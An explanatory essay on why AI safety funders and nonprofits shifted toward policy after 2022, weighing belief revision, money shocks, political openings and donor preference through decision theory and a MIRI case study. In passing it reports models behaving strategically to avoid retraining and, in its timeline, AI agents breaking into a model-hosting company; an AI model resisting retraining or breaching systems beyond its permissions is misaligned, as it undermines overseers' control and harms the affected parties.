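# Changed beliefs or changed circumstances? How to read strategy shifts by AI safety organizations after 2022

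## What changed after 2022, and four explanations for it

AI safety, as a branch of philanthropy and nonprofit work, aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe through misuse or loss of human control. After 2022, many funders and nonprofits in the field made a strategy shift, a lasting change in how an organization spends its money and staff time. Most moved toward policy work and public communication. In a single month, the field had lost a major funder and ChatGPT had made AI a subject of general conversation. Either event could have redirected budgets without changing anyone's opinion of the danger. The people involved may also have become more worried, which is how outsiders often read these shifts.

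### The organizations and what they changed

The biggest grantmaker in the field is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Good Ventures is still its main source of money, and the couple have given over $4 billion with its help, across all causes, according to Coefficient Giving (2025). The FTX Future Fund was newer, and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX used it to fund projects meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects. When the fund launched in February 2022, the FTX Foundation team planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and thought they could in principle deploy up to $1 billion.

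Among the nonprofits, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), founded in 2000, worked for years mainly on alignment, the technical problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. 80,000 Hours gives career advice and grew out of effective altruism, a movement that urges people to give and work where they will do the most good per dollar or hour. The Future of Life Institute, founded by five people in 2014, makes grants and lobbies governments over large-scale risks from technology. It had an endowment of about $666 million in 2021.

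MIRI made the plainest turn toward politics. Its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) describes "broad public communication and policy change" as the organization's new top priority. A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute had published an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of the most powerful systems for at least six months, and more than 30,000 people signed it. Open Philanthropy moved more slowly. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, its chief executive, Berger, and a colleague, Oehlsen, write that in the early years, from 2015, its grants went to academic research, new institutions and the training of specialists because few obvious interventions existed. The work they now value includes specific legislative proposals, journalism about AI and attempts to build broad public awareness of the risks.

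Some organizations also narrowed their attention to AI. On 20 March 2025, 80,000 Hours (2025) announced that it would focus its proactive effort on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, and do little or no research into careers unrelated to it. In September 2026, the funder Coefficient Giving sought founders for new AI safety initiatives through *Project Tailwind*. But the narrowing was uneven. Coefficient Giving was at the same time raising money from other donors for causes far from AI, including a $125 million fund to fight lead poisoning.

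People also began to ask who funds AI safety organizations. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* discloses that Coefficient Giving is the outlet's primary funder. It reported that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, refuses money from AI companies and their executives, while MIRI and several others had no published policy on gifts from the companies' employees. Less friendly inquiries followed. In September 2026 the Substack author Kevin Bass alleged, in a post with nearly five million views, that Moskovitz's shares in the AI company Anthropic help to pay for METR, which tests Anthropic's models. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeated the claim without checking it, but included Moskovitz's reply that his foundation holds all the shares and that they bring him no personal benefit. The Stanford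 Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* went further and inferred a premeditated campaign from grants, past jobs and political donations. The article is careless in places (it describes Jaan Tallinn as leading the Future of Life Institute, whose president is Max Tegmark), but it is fairly typical of the scrutiny these organizations now face.

### Nineteen days in November 2022

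| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 February 2022 | The FTX Future Fund opens |
| 11 November 2022 | FTX files for bankruptcy |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4; a week later the Future of Life Institute publishes its pause letter |
| 30 May 2023 | Hundreds of AI experts and executives sign a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI |
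| During 2023 | MIRI turns to policy and communication |
| 2024 | Good Ventures withdraws from several causes |
| 20 March 2025 | 80,000 Hours announces its focus on AGI |
| 18 November 2025 | Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models |
| 19 November 2026 | Anthropic's shares begin trading on the Nasdaq exchange |

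The usual way to find out what an event did to an organization is to compare the time before it with the time after. Suppose that a nonprofit spent a tenth of its budget on policy in 2022 and half in 2023. The difference is the sum of everything that happened in between:

*change in policy share = effect of lost money + effect of the political opening + effect of changed beliefs + effect of donors' wishes*

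The comparison gives only the total change. Any division of that total among the four explanations fits equally well, including those in which some effects are negative. For example, an organization that lost a grant and found a new audience in the same month may show no change in its total budget, although both events affected it strongly.

FTX's collapse and ChatGPT's release were only nineteen days apart, which leaves almost no evidence of how organizations responded to the collapse alone. Budgets are usually annual, and nonprofits explain their strategies less often than that. Open Philanthropy did pause most of its new grants in the areas FTX had also funded during those nineteen days. But its staff expected to need about a month to settle on new standards, so even this pause was due to end after ChatGPT's release.

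Politicians took months to respond to the release of ChatGPT, which slightly widens the gap between the collapse of FTX and the political opening. But organizations that had counted on FTX also needed months to find other money or to shrink, so the wider gap does little to separate the two explanations. A more serious problem is that ChatGPT brought AI to legislators' attention and also showed specialists what such systems could do, so the timing of a shift in late 2022 can't show whether an organization was responding to a new audience or had changed its beliefs.

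### Three beliefs that can change separately

"They changed their minds" is too vague to test because the people involved hold at least three kinds of belief that affect strategy.

A risk estimate, or p(doom) in slang, is the probability someone gives to a catastrophe caused by AI. In MIRI's strategy update, its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, recalls Senator Chuck Schumer opening a 2023 Senate forum by asking the guests for theirs. A timeline is the date by which someone expects AI of a stated capability. The capability matters because a forecast of "transformative" AI, for example, is different from a forecast of AGI. Open Philanthropy's staff estimated in 2016 that there was at least a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2036, and they defined it as AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Tractability is how much an extra dollar or hour of a given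 kind of work is expected to reduce the risk. Coefficient Giving defines it similarly but only for money, as how much philanthropic funding can contribute to further progress.

Beliefs about how likely a catastrophe is, how soon it might come, and whether anyone can prevent it can change independently. Someone may think catastrophe is likely but distant, or near but impossible to prevent. In 2020 Luke Muehlhauser, who directed Open Philanthropy's program on AI governance, did not know whether tighter regulation in the United States and Europe would lower the risk or raise it. A few years later Berger and Oehlsen wrote that governments had many policy levers they could and should use right away, while the focus on the highest-stakes risks had not changed since the early days. That looks like a large change in beliefs about how tractable policy work is, and it doesn't require any change in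 the risk estimate.

Staff at 80,000 Hours have ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, so that ranking cannot explain the organization's shift in 2025. Shorter timelines might explain it. The staff wrote that AGI by 2030 was plausible, much sooner than most of them would have predicted five years before. Early in 2026 they changed "by 2030" to "within the next decade" but kept the strategy. In a footnote to the current version of 80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), they explain that they now put more probability on AGI arriving between 2030 and 2035 than in the years before.

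### The four explanations

Belief revision here means a change in a risk estimate, a timeline or a tractability judgment. The organizations themselves give this explanation most readily, and the case for it is good. Their staff follow AI for a living, and there were many developments to follow. Berger and Oehlsen list agents that can operate a browser without supervision, over $200 billion of spending on AI data centers in 2024, and experiments in which models behaved strategically to avoid retraining. Some of the shifts also meant giving up something valuable. One critic who replied to the 80,000 Hours announcement objected that nobody could easily replicate a careers service with thirteen years of refinement and community trust behind it. The staff conceded that the downsides were real and went ahead. People rarely narrow a successful institution without a strong reason, and a sincere change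 of timeline would be one.

A money shock, meaning a sudden gain or loss of funds (actual or expected), can change an organization's strategy without anyone changing their mind. Open Philanthropy made the clearest case for this explanation in its November 2022 statement on the FTX collapse. Its leadership said that if the Future Fund stopped giving, they would be choosing among many more applicants and would have to refuse grants they would previously have made. They also affirmed their commitment to the same focus areas and still expected to spend billions of dollars on them. Grantees could therefore lose funding even if nobody had lowered their opinion of the work or their estimate of the danger.

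Gains work the same way. Berger expects wealth from AI companies to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy (Stan, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, 2026). This projection covers all causes and depended on Anthropic and OpenAI going public, which Anthropic has since done (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Chen suspects in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026) that established donors such as Moskovitz and Tallinn are also heavily exposed to AI valuations. But a sudden change in funding doesn't explain well why an organization favors one kind of work over another. A nonprofit that loses a third of its income has to cut something, but the loss alone gives it no reason to cut research and keep the people who talk to Congress.

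The political opening is most useful for explaining the direction of the shifts. A political opening is a period in which governments and the public are unusually ready to act on an issue, and the argument is that such periods are short and a sensible organization uses them. 80,000 Hours appealed to one when it spoke of a "window of opportunity" before laws and norms are set, and MIRI's leaders cited a more receptive public alongside their declining hope for technical research. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, thezvi relays a later example, an account from the autumn of 2026 by Nate Soares, MIRI's president, who used to fight for lawmakers' attention. Soares had arranged to meet one representative, but about six others, by his estimate, stopped by to ask how much time was left and what to do. An hour in Washington had become more valuable, whether or not Soares had become more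 frightened. An organization that responds to an opening does revise one belief, its estimate of how tractable policy work is, but its risk estimate and timeline can stay the same.

Critics of the funders emphasize donor preference, meaning what a donor wants funded or avoided for reasons other than the work's estimated effect. They can cite Coefficient Giving's renaming announcement, which states that "Donor preferences structurally dominate giving," although Coefficient Giving was describing philanthropy at large and presented this as a fault it hopes to correct. In a field where one grantmaker holds a large share of the money, a donor would not need to issue instructions, because staff can guess what will get funded and groups that guess wrong shrink. Transformer reported that Holly Elmore, who runs the protest group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of declining to fund her organization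 because the funder serves Anthropic's interests. A commenter cited in the same article predicts that donors from the AI industry will hesitate "to bite the hand that feeds them". Elmore has a stake in the matter, and a refusal alone proves little, because a grantmaker who thinks a protest group is ineffective would also refuse to fund it.

More than one of the four explanations can apply at once. 80,000 Hours' 2025 announcement combined shorter timelines with a political window. The organization was also changing internally. Its review of the period lists the new focus alongside the appointment of a chief executive in January 2024, after a long interim that followed the FTX collapse, and a separation from its parent charity on 1 April 2025, twelve days after the announcement. The explanations can also have a common cause, since a striking advance in AI may, within a few weeks, shorten timelines,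 alarm legislators and raise the price of lab equity (shares in AI companies held by founders, employees, early investors or foundations). Belief, opportunity and money will then each appear to explain whatever the organizations do next.

### Why the answer matters

Most people cannot judge the technical arguments about AI risk for themselves, so they watch those who can. If a research institute gives up much of its research to campaign for an international halt to AI development, this suggests that its researchers have seen something alarming only to the extent that the shift reflects a change in what informed people believe. The shift is not evidence about AI if the institute moved because a cryptocurrency donor went bankrupt or because senators began to return its calls. Even a real change in belief may not bear on the danger. If the institute now thinks lobbying is more likely to succeed,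 that is useful to someone deciding where to work, but it gives the public no new reason for alarm.

The number of organizations that shift can also mislead. If ten nonprofits depend on one funder and change course when its priorities change, their shifts may reflect a single judgment, or none about AI at all. That would be much weaker evidence than ten nonprofits separately reaching the same view of the danger. It is just as easy to miss a change in belief by watching only strategy, since an organization whose staff have become much more afraid may carry on as before for lack of money or an audience.

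## Why a change of strategy does not reveal a change of belief

What an organization does depends on its beliefs, aims, means and opportunities together, so a change in its actions does not by itself show which of these changed. Suppose that two foundations both double their grants for AI policy this year. At one, the staff have become more afraid of AI. At the other, nobody's opinion has changed, but the founder has made friends with a senator and enjoys the work. Someone who saw only the two foundations' accounts could not tell which was which. Economists call this an identification problem, and they have studied it mostly in people who choose colleges, play laboratory games and make bets.

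### Beliefs and aims behind the same choice

Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, uses the ultimatum game to illustrate the problem. In this experiment, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other player rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half, which experimenters have taken as evidence that people like fairness. Manski imagines six proposers. Three care only about their own payoff and three care equally about both players' payoffs, and the members of each group differ in how likely they think the other player is to accept a low offer. With $100 to divide, the selfish proposers offer $25, $50 and $50, and the fair-minded ones offer $50, $50 and about $67. Four of the six therefore offer an even split, but two of those four are selfish and offer half because they think a lower offer is too likely to be rejected.

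Economists usually infer people's preferences from their choices by assuming that those people's expectations are correct. Manski thinks this assumption is rarely plausible, because ordinary people face the same shortage of evidence as economists, who often disagree about the right answer. He points out that if students ignore their own ability when they estimate what college will earn them, a researcher who assumes they account for it may wrongly conclude that they don't care about earnings. Commentators on AI nonprofits tend instead to assume that an organization's aims are fixed and infer its beliefs from its spending, which can lead to the same kind of error. Manski proposes asking people how likely they think different outcomes are and using the answers alongside their choices.

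Since the 1930s, many decision theorists have hoped to measure a person's beliefs by the bets she will take, assuming that people bet on what they think will happen. This works only if money is worth the same to her whichever way the bet turns out. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) describes a political expert who believes that a candidate will win, but thinks his victory would be such a disaster that no winnings could matter to her afterwards. She has no reason to bet on him, so anyone who copies her bets will be misled about the election.

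In a well-known example from decision theory, Mr. Smith's wife needs a dangerous operation. Mr. Smith, a surgeon, thinks it is as likely to kill her as to cure her, but he would enjoy every dollar half as much without her. He therefore prefers bets that pay if she lives. An observer who assumes that money is worth the same to him either way will infer from his bets that he puts her chance of survival at two in three.

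More bets would not correct the observer's mistake. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, gives a short proof. Let *p* be the probability someone gives to a state of the world and *u* the value she puts on an outcome in that state. Now choose any other probability *q* (above zero) and adjust the value to match:

*p × u = q × (p/q × u)*

If we change the probability a person gives each state of the world and rescale the values of outcomes in that state to compensate, each option keeps its expected value and she makes the same choices. For example, a donor may give an AI catastrophe a probability of 10 percent and value a protective measure at 100 if the catastrophe happens. She will act like a donor whose figures are 20 percent and 50, provided that we also adjust the values in the world without a catastrophe. Her choices establish only that she doesn't put the probability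 at zero. AI risk is close to the worst case for inferring probabilities from choices, since nobody could collect winnings from a bet on human extinction.

*On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) gets around the difficulty by adding a person's hypothetical preferences to her actual ones. One could ask a funder how she would divide her money if the chance of an AI catastrophe were 10 percent, then ask again for 20 percent, and see which answer matches what she does. Her answers would be statements rather than choices, but Baccelli argues that any complete solution must similarly use evidence beyond choices.

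Some theorists allow an exception for people who can influence the event they are uncertain about, and a funder trying to prevent a catastrophe hopes to be one of them. Baccelli (2019) disputes that this is the only exception. The exception probably helps little here, because an observer would need to know how much the funder thinks each grant lowers the risk. That is her tractability judgment, which is one of the unknowns.

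### A funder with three causes

A small model shows what this means for budgets. A funder divides a budget *B* among global health, technical AI research and AI policy. Each cause has a score, and the funder spends in proportion to the scores:

*score = donor weight × value*

*value of AI work = risk estimate × tractability*

*spending on a cause = B × its score ÷ the sum of all scores*

The donor weight, which represents donor preference, is 1 if the donor cares only about the effect of the work and higher if he simply likes the cause. Suppose all three weights are 1, the risk estimate is 10 percent, and tractability is 400 for research and 200 for policy, in arbitrary units. Research then scores 40 and policy 20. If global health has a value of 40 and the funder has a budget of 100, initial spending is 40 on research, 20 on policy and 40 on global health.

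| What changes | Global health | Technical research | AI policy | Policy's share of budget | Policy's share of AI money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 40 | 20 | 20% | 33% |
| The risk estimate doubles | 25 | 50 | 25 | 25% | 33% |
| Policy tractability triples | 28.6 | 28.6 | 42.9 | 43% | 60% |
| The donor's weight on policy triples | 28.6 | 28.6 | 42.9 | 43% | 60% |
| The budget halves, and research needs at least 30 to run | 33.3 | 0 | 16.7 | 33% | 100% |

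When the risk estimate doubles, the scores become 40, 80 and 40, so policy gets a quarter of the money. When the budget halves, the funder would like to spend 20 on research, 20 on health and 10 on policy. Research can't run on 20, so she drops it and divides the 50 between health and policy in the old ratio of two to one. Policy's share of the budget rises in all four cases. Someone who knew only that it had risen could not tell whether the funder had become more worried about the risk, become more hopeful about Congress, deferred more to her donor or lost part of her budget.

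A higher risk estimate moves money between causes, but it does not move money between the two kinds of AI work. Dividing policy spending by research spending shows why:

*policy ÷ research = (weight on policy × policy tractability) ÷ (weight on research × research tractability)*

A higher estimate of the risk from AI raises the value of research and of policy work by the same factor, so it gives no reason to switch from one to the other. This weakens the popular reading of the shifts after 2022, that organizations came to fear AI more. Much of the change was a move from research toward policy and communication. Some of the organizations that made this move already worked on little besides AI, so greater fear of AI would not, by itself, lead them to lobby more and do less research.

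Spending data can't separate how much a donor likes policy from how useful the donor believes it is, because only the product of the two enters the score. Tripling either one has the same effect as multiplying the donor's liking by six while halving everyone's estimate of policy's usefulness. This is Baccelli's proof with a donor's weight in place of the value of an outcome. Ten more years of accounts wouldn't resolve the ambiguity, though a candid memo might.

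A smaller budget changes the mix of an organization's work only if some activity has a fixed cost, as a laboratory does, or if the returns to spending diminish faster in one activity than in another. Without the minimum of 30 for research, the halved budget would be split 20, 20 and 10, the same shares as before.

When returns diminish faster in one area than in another, a larger budget can change how a funder divides its money even if its beliefs stay the same. Suppose the funder splits its AI budget of 60 into 40 for research and 20 for policy. Suppose also that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to spending in policy, but inversely proportional to the square root of spending in research. If the AI budget doubles to 120, the funder will do best to spend 90 on research and 30 on policy, which reduces policy's share from a third to a quarter.

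Some of these lessons depend on the model. The proportional rule suits a funder for whom each doubling of spending on a cause adds the same amount of good, with a larger amount for causes with higher scores. If returns did not diminish, she would give everything to the cause with the highest score. Doubling the risk estimate would then send the whole budget to technical research, leaving none for policy, so even the rise in policy's share depends on the proportional rule.

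The risk estimate also cancels only under two assumptions. The first is that returns diminish in the same way in research and policy. In the example with unequal returns, a higher risk estimate would enlarge the AI budget and so tilt it toward research. The second is that the risk estimate and tractability are separate beliefs, which in practice they may not be. Suppose a researcher decides that alignment is much harder than she had thought, so her risk estimate doubles and the tractability of technical research halves. The scores become 40, 40 and 40, and policy gets a third of the budget instead of a fifth. It would be fair to say that pessimism caused this, but the money moved from research to policy because she became more pessimistic about the research, not because her risk estimate rose. Beliefs about timelines can also affect the allocation, though they aren't in the model, because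 a project that needs ten years is worth less to someone who expects AGI in five.

Tractability and donor weight are much harder to tell apart. An observer can confuse them under any rule for turning scores into spending, as long as the donor's wishes act as a multiplier. If the donor sets a limit instead, an observer may be able to tell them apart. For example, if a donor allows no more than 20 for policy, the funder will stay at 20 however promising policy becomes, and an observer who knows that Congress has become far more receptive might notice that spending hasn't risen and wonder why.

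### Where a political opening fits

Belief and opportunity partly overlap as explanations for a change of strategy. In the model, a political opening, which John Kingdon called a policy window in his classic account, makes policy work more tractable. But an opening puts the funder in the third row of the table only once she notices it, and a nonprofit whose staff wrongly think that Congress is ready to act will shift just as far as one whose staff are right.

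New opportunities can also change an organization's strategy without anyone revising an estimate, so the choice between changed beliefs and changed circumstances is only partly a false one. For example, if newspaper coverage brings in donors who had never thought about AI, a nonprofit may add policy staff because it can finally afford them.

### What each explanation predicts

The explanations do differ when we look beyond the direction of a shift. The table treats each explanation as if it were the only one that applied. "Levels" are amounts of money or staff time, and "shares" are fractions of the total.

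| Explanation | Timing | Levels and shares | Reversal | Differences between organizations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher risk estimate | After new evidence about the danger, whatever the state of the budget | AI gains on other causes in both; the mix within AI stays about the same | If the estimate falls | Large where AI competes with other causes, small where all the work is on AI |
| Shorter timeline, or less hope for research | After new forecasts or disappointing results | Slow work loses to quick work, even within an unchanged total | If forecasts lengthen or research recovers | Follow the staff's own forecasts, whoever pays them |
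| Money shock | After the gain or loss, or once people expect it | Levels move everywhere; shares move only with fixed costs or unequal returns | When the money goes or comes back | Follow exposure to the lost or new money |
| Political opening | After hearings, elections or a surge of public interest | Policy gains in both; research may keep its level | When officials lose interest | Large for groups with access to officials, including groups that think the risk is small |
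| Donor preference | After a donor arrives, leaves or changes his wishes | Favored work gains and unwelcome work shrinks | When the donor is replaced | Confined to that donor's grantees and to groups that hope to join them |

The amount an organization spends on policy is worth checking, as well as the share of its budget. In the model, halving the budget raises policy's share from 20 to 33 percent but cuts the money for policy from 20 to 16.7. In the other three cases, both the share and the money rise. A nonprofit that announces a new emphasis on policy but has fewer people working on it than before has probably lost funding.

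The column on reversal describes something an observer can wait for, but organizations are slow to undo what they have done. A nonprofit that closed its research group for lack of funds can't reopen it as soon as a new grant arrives, because the researchers have found other jobs. Beliefs can also move back a little without changing the strategy, as when staff at 80,000 Hours pushed their timeline somewhat later but kept the strategy that the earlier one had helped to justify. So a strategy that reverses after its supposed cause does is good evidence for that cause, but a strategy that stays in place is only weak evidence for any explanation.

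### How much a piece of evidence is worth

A likelihood ratio puts a number on the strength of evidence. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if one explanation is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if another is true. Multiplying the odds one started with by the ratio gives the new odds:

*new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio*

In the model, policy's share of the budget rises under every explanation, so the rise is equally probable under each, and learning of it should leave the odds between them unchanged. Suppose we then learn that AI spending grew at the expense of global health, while the split between research and policy hardly moved. To use invented figures, that might have a probability of 60 percent if the risk estimate had risen and 10 percent if there had been a political opening. Because the evidence is six times as probable under a higher risk estimate, someone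 who had thought an opening three times as likely as a rise in the estimate would now think the rise twice as likely as the opening.

Each likelihood ratio compares two specific explanations. "Their beliefs did not change" is too broad to be one of them, because it covers everything from a bankruptcy to a donor's whim, and the evidence may be likely under some of these and unlikely under others. Two explanations can also both be true, so a ratio that strongly favors lost money does not show that beliefs stayed the same. Ratios for several pieces of evidence can be multiplied only if each piece would still be new information to someone who knew the explanation and had seen the other pieces. For example, five employees who repeat the official account in separate interviews provide little more evidence than one.

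The political scientist Stephen Van Evera classified evidence without using numbers. What he called a hoop test is a search for evidence that must exist if an explanation is true. Failing the test seriously weakens the explanation, but passing supports it only slightly, because rival explanations might pass too. A smoking-gun test is a search for evidence that only one explanation would produce. Finding that evidence nearly proves the explanation, but failing to find it is only weak evidence against it.

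Likelihood ratios show why one test is informative mainly when an explanation fails it and the other mainly when an explanation passes it. If evidence turns up 95 percent of the time when an explanation is true and 60 percent of the time when its rival is true, finding it favors the explanation by a ratio of about 1.6, while not finding it favors the rival by a ratio of 8. If evidence turns up 20 percent of the time under the explanation and 1 percent under its rival, finding it favors the explanation by a ratio of 20, and not finding it barely changes the odds.

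A money shock can explain a new strategy only if the organization lost the money, or expected to, before it decided on the strategy. This is a hoop test, and belief revision faces a similar one, since a forecast that changed six months after the decision can't have caused it. A smoking gun for donor preference would be a letter in which a donor offers to renew a grant if the nonprofit drops a program that he finds embarrassing. For belief revision, it might be a private memo that argues for the new strategy from a revised forecast and was written while funds were steady and legislators were still indifferent. Such documents are rare and nonprofits seldom publish them, so we can infer very little from their absence from the public record. Van Evera called evidence that meets neither standard a straw in the wind, and most of what outsiders know about AI safety organizations is of this kind.

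### Governments that learn and governments that adjust

Scholars of foreign policy have argued over the same question for decades. When a government abandons a war or makes peace with an old enemy, they disagree about whether its leaders changed their beliefs or merely ran out of options. Levy called the subject a conceptual minefield in *Learning and foreign policy* (1994), and Zaki still does in *Policy Learning*.

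Levy defines learning as a change in people's beliefs, skills or procedures that comes from observing and interpreting experience. Others contrast learning with adaptation. Bar-Siman-Tov, in *Adaptation and Learning in Conflict Management, Reduction, and Resolution*, follows the political scientist Ernst Haas, who says an actor adapts when it changes its behavior in response to events without questioning its beliefs about cause and effect. Levy prefers the term "structural adjustment" because "adaptation" has a different meaning in biology.

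The parallel with nonprofits seems close. A charity that shrinks because its donor went bankrupt has adjusted, while one that shrinks its research program because the research now seems hopeless has learned. Levy also describes Bar-Siman-Tov's four steps from experience to new policy: experience changes leaders' beliefs, the leaders consider a new policy, they adopt it despite obstacles, and institutions gather the political support to carry it out. Learning can stop at any step. Levy cites Sarah Mendelson's argument that the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov had concluded that his country must withdraw from Afghanistan but that doing so was politically impossible. Someone watching only Soviet troops would have thought he had learned nothing. A nonprofit would give much the same impression if its staff had lost faith in its program but its donors had not.

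The parallel is weaker for separating changed beliefs from changed circumstances, where it would be most useful. Levy distinguishes causal learning, about which actions lead to which results, from diagnostic learning, about the situation and what other people want and intend. A nonprofit that notices senators' new interest in AI has learned diagnostically, but most critics would say that it had seized an opportunity. Haas's distinction is also awkward here. He counts it as adaptation when an actor finds that its old methods no longer work and tries others for the same end, but a research institute that gives up on research for this reason has revised its judgment of how tractable the research is.

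Levy points out a deeper difficulty in a footnote. If people update their probabilities exactly as the evidence requires, then the evidence explains the change and their minds contribute nothing, so this kind of learning is more like structural adjustment. AI safety organizations take pride in updating this way. By Levy's reasoning, a staff that shortened its timelines after seeing GPT-4, just as any careful person would have, was responding to circumstances. That may be the right description for a historian of the organization, but for an outsider who wants to know whether to worry about AI, this kind of change is the most informative, because it depends so little on the quirks of the people who made it. We therefore can't use Levy's categories to judge what a strategy shift is worth as evidence, though his four steps remain a good list of places to look.

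Levy also recognizes that people sometimes cite lessons for effect. Harry Truman often invoked the failure to stop Hitler at Munich when he defended his policies. The political scientist Jack Snyder saw these references as a tool of persuasion, while Levy thinks Truman had really learned from Munich. Levy quotes the scholar David Robertson, who found that people use lessons as leverage wherever the facts are in dispute, the values are complex and partisan differences are sharp. The first two conditions clearly hold for AI risk, and when an organization explains its new strategy in public, its readers usually include donors, recruits and legislators.

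## What organizations say about their reasons: the case of MIRI

An organization can honestly misstate its reasons. Psychologists have found that people often misreport why they chose something even when they have no motive to lie, and an organization that needs to please donors may have such a motive. Still, its statements are often the only direct evidence of what its leaders believed, though some are much better evidence than others. MIRI left an unusually long record of such statements.

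### Honest people with wrong reasons

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made the classic case against self-reported reasons in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, 52 passersby in a store looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, yet nobody mentioned position when asked for reasons. When the experimenters asked directly whether position could have mattered, virtually everyone denied it.

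Nisbett and Wilson thought that people mostly explain their own choices using theories of behavior shared by everyone around them. In several other studies, they described the situation to outsiders and asked what would influence a person in it. The outsiders' guesses closely resembled the participants' reports about themselves, which suggests that the participants were guessing too.

The psychologists Smith and Miller objected in 1978 that the shoppers could not have noticed the effect of position, which appears only when someone tallies many people's choices. That is fair for the stockings, but it doesn't apply to an experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and two colleagues, *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005). They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive.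 On some trials the experimenter then gave participants the photograph they had chosen and asked them to explain the choice. Three times in each session he used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed one, they defended a face they had just rejected, and some cited features that only that face had, such as earrings. Their explanations were about as detailed, emotional and confident as the ones they gave for their real choices.

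Neither experiment closely resembles a strategy decision. The participants spent seconds on a choice that hardly mattered to them, while MIRI's leaders spent more than two years looking for a new plan, argued about it in writing and dated what they wrote. They also had colleagues who could contradict them, unlike a lone shopper. But MIRI had a motive the shoppers lacked, which was to impress donors and recruits. Several people may also back the same decision for different reasons, leaving no single true reason to report.

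Here too, vivid detail, confidence and plausibility are poor signs that an explanation is true. By 2025, almost anyone in AI safety would have guessed that a nonprofit had changed its plans because timelines had shortened. A nonprofit that gives this reason may well be right, but people would expect to hear it whether or not it was true.

### What makes a statement informative

A stated reason is good evidence if the organization would have been unlikely to give it unless it were true. Sometimes the timing shows this. If a director writes in June that she has lost faith in her research program, and her main donor goes bankrupt in November, she can't have invented the loss of faith to cover for the bankruptcy. A reason is also more credible if it embarrasses the people who give it or puts their income at risk, because people seldom volunteer such things when they are false.

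A good statement is also specific about what changed, which is different from the kind of detail that Johansson and Hall's participants supplied so easily. "We expected AGI around 2050 and now expect it around 2035" states two beliefs that someone can check against older documents, while a detailed description of how fast AI is moving gives them nothing to check.

Finally, an organization should give the same reasons to different audiences. If it tells donors that new evidence persuaded it and tells recruits that the jobs are in Washington, it has adapted at least one account to its audience. But consistency is the easiest of these features to fake, because a communications team can use the same paragraph everywhere.

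### How MIRI gave up on research and turned to politics

MIRI's leaders lost hope in their main research program well before they took up politics. They began the program in 2017 to find new ways to build AI that people could align, without relying on gradient descent, the process of gradual adjustment that developers use to train today's systems. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) quotes Nate Soares, then the executive director, as saying the project had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, a MIRI co-founder, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. They had been moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive. Soares didn't know whether to blame their execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory.

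Some of the staff left. MIRI's list of possible next steps did not include policy. All of them were forms of research, such as housing a wider range of approaches or committing to a new one after a period of exploration.

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced in a post that MIRI's new strategy was "Death with Dignity". He thought humanity would almost certainly not survive advanced AI, and he urged people to improve the odds anyway, without expecting to succeed. He measured dignity by the logarithm of the odds of survival, so a project that doubles a tiny chance earns one unit of dignity, no matter how tiny. Because of the date, some readers wondered whether he was joking. A colleague replied, with Yudkowsky's and Soares's approval, that the title and the closing exchange were jokes but the pessimism was real. He added that MIRI's researchers did not all share it to the same degree. In a survey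 the year before, five of them had given estimates of the risk ranging from 66 to 98 percent.

The post came seven months before FTX's collapse and eight before ChatGPT. The FTX Future Fund had opened only a month earlier, so a shortage of money can't explain Yudkowsky's gloom. He was also gloomy about politics. He didn't think the main problem was getting people to listen, because even if DeepMind and Anthropic held back, Facebook's AI researchers would destroy the world perhaps a year later. By the spring of 2022, MIRI's best-known member had lost hope in research but saw no better prospect in persuading people.

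He began campaigning within a year. In March 2023 he wrote an article in *TIME* calling for an indefinite worldwide ban on large new training runs. According to Harlan Stewart, who writes MIRI's newsletter, the article was the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week and led to worried questions at a White House press briefing.

In January 2024 Malo Bourgon, the new chief executive, explained the change in a strategy update. MIRI had adopted three objectives during 2023 (policy, communications and research), and he expected research to get the lowest priority. The leaders had changed their minds because they had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and because the moderate success of their communications had given them more hope for an international agreement to halt the most advanced AI. Bourgon said that ChatGPT and other developments had shifted public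 debate, and that officials and the public had been more receptive than MIRI expected. He also wrote that some staff had found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more impressive than they expected. Even so, he thought policy work was very unlikely to save humanity and recommended it only because the other plans looked worse.

### How well these statements hold up

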